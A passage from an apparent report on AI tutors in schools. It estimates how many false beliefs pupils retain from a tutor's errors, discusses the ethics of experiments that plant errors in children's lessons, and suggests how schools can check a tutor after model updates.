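A school can combine these measures into a rough estimate of how many false beliefs its pupils will retain. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a robot makes 600 statements to a pupil in a term, 1% of them are wrong, she accepts 60% of the wrong ones, and she still believes half of those at a later test:

600 × 0.01 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 1.8 retained false beliefs

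If the robot's body raised acceptance from 60% to 70%, the total would rise from 1.8 to 2.1. If a better model or an answer key halved the error rate, the total would fall to 0.9. If pupils accepted every mistake, the total would be 3.0, and it could go higher only if the robot made more mistakes or pupils remembered more of them.

Error rates can vary much more than this. Human tutors who reviewed the AI's draft messages in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* flagged factual errors in about 0.1% of them, while 17% of the Scratch tutor's replies in class contained a central factual error. The two AI tutors did different jobs and the researchers counted errors differently, but counting alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. A school therefore cannot make a useful estimate without measuring its own tutor's error rate, even if it knows a lot about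 children's trust. It also should not assume 60% acceptance for a tutor that is wrong 17% of the time, since pupils might notice the errors and stop believing it.

The estimate counts all false beliefs equally. Giving Tesla sole credit for alternating current is one wrong fact, but a false rule about decimals could cause errors throughout a page of homework. Because the estimate is an average, it also doesn't show how false beliefs are distributed among pupils. An average of 1.8 could mean that nearly every pupil retains two false beliefs, or that a third of them retain five or six while the rest retain none. Teachers would want to know which, because pupils who believe almost everything the robot tells them need a different kind of help.

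The school should also estimate what pupils gain. With the same invented numbers, a pupil who accepts and remembers true statements at the same rates as false ones would retain about 178 of the 594 true statements. If the robot raised her acceptance of all statements to 70%, she would retain about 208, a gain of about 30 true beliefs, along with about 0.3 more false ones. If it raised her acceptance of only the wrong statements, she would gain no true beliefs.

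### Planting errors in children's lessons

An experiment with planted errors deceives children in a place where they should be able to trust what they hear. Rutatola and colleagues addressed this by using easy sums, telling pupils the truth straight afterwards, having teachers watch every session, informing parents beforehand and giving them two weeks after the experiment to withdraw their children's data. These are good safeguards, but using only obvious mistakes means studying the ones pupils are least likely to believe.

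In their chatbot workshops, Ozturk and colleagues obtained written consent from parents and agreement from the pupils. However, all pupils did the same activities whether or not they were in the study, and the planted errors were set for the whole course. Pupils whose parents had refused consent may therefore have met the errors too. It would be better to give those pupils the same lessons with every statement correct.

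Children would still hear mistakes from a real tutor if researchers planted none. Jacobs and colleagues questioned whether it was responsible to use their Scratch tutor with children after it made factual errors in 15% of its replies in the trial run. They went ahead with a time limit of about 45 minutes, a teacher always in the room and the video about mistakes. On average, each pupil still heard nearly nine replies with a central factual error in one lesson. The experiment with four planted errors in eight lessons would expose pupils to far fewer mistakes, and the researchers would know exactly what to correct.

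The delayed test creates the hardest ethical conflict, because researchers have to leave a false belief uncorrected to learn whether it lasts. They can limit the harm by choosing minor facts, avoiding health, safety and anything on a coming exam, and waiting days rather than months. An ethics committee might reasonably allow a child to believe for a week that a river is longer than it is, but not that a poisonous berry is safe to eat. Made-up material would be safer still, but pupils would have no prior knowledge to weigh against the tutor's claims, so it could be used only to study how they learn new things.

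Researchers could tell pupils in advance that the tutor will sometimes be wrong, without saying when. This would make the experiment more honest and more like ordinary use, where schools should give the same warning. Rutatola and colleagues worry that a warning might make pupils learn less, because they could no longer fully trust the tutor. The warning probably would not make pupils suspicious enough to ruin the experiment, since nine of the pupils who saw the video about the Scratch tutor still trusted it to always be correct.

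After the delayed test, a teacher should go through every planted error with the pupils, explain why it was wrong and say that the researchers planted it. Pupils who believed the errors should not feel foolish, so it would help to tell them how many others believed them too. The teacher should also explain that ordinary AI tutors make unplanned mistakes. Otherwise, pupils might conclude, as some Tanzanian pupils did, that a robot's wrong answers are a test. A short quiz some days later would show which corrections had worked, and the teacher could repeat the others.

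### Checking the tutor after the school has bought it

Even a good evaluation goes out of date when the company changes the model. Jacobs and colleagues had to use whatever version Google was offering, so they tested one version in November and taught with another in December. A school should ask its supplier for notice of such changes. The school could also keep a fixed set of recorded pupil questions, including mumbled and incomplete ones, and play them to the robot after each update to check for new mistakes.

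To count a robot's mistakes in ordinary lessons, someone has to read what it said, and nobody can do that at Altus. A school could balance privacy and checking by keeping only the text, with names removed, and deleting it after a month. It would still need parents' permission and strict limits on who could read the transcripts, because pupils sometimes mention private matters.

Teachers would have to read many replies to find rare mistakes. If a robot is wrong in 1% of its replies, a teacher who reads 100 of them at random has a 37% chance of finding no mistakes. If she reads 300 without finding any, she can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, provided she would recognise a mistake when she saw one. At the Scratch tutor's pace, 300 replies amount to about six lessons for one pupil.

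When a teacher finds that the robot has made a mistake, she can ask the pupils who heard it what they think before she corrects it. She could ask the same question in a class that did not hear it, to see how many pupils would have been wrong anyway. This takes a few minutes, requires no deception, and uses real mistakes made by the school's own robot. Schools that pooled their results could gradually learn which mistakes pupils believe and remember, including kinds that researchers had not thought to plant.
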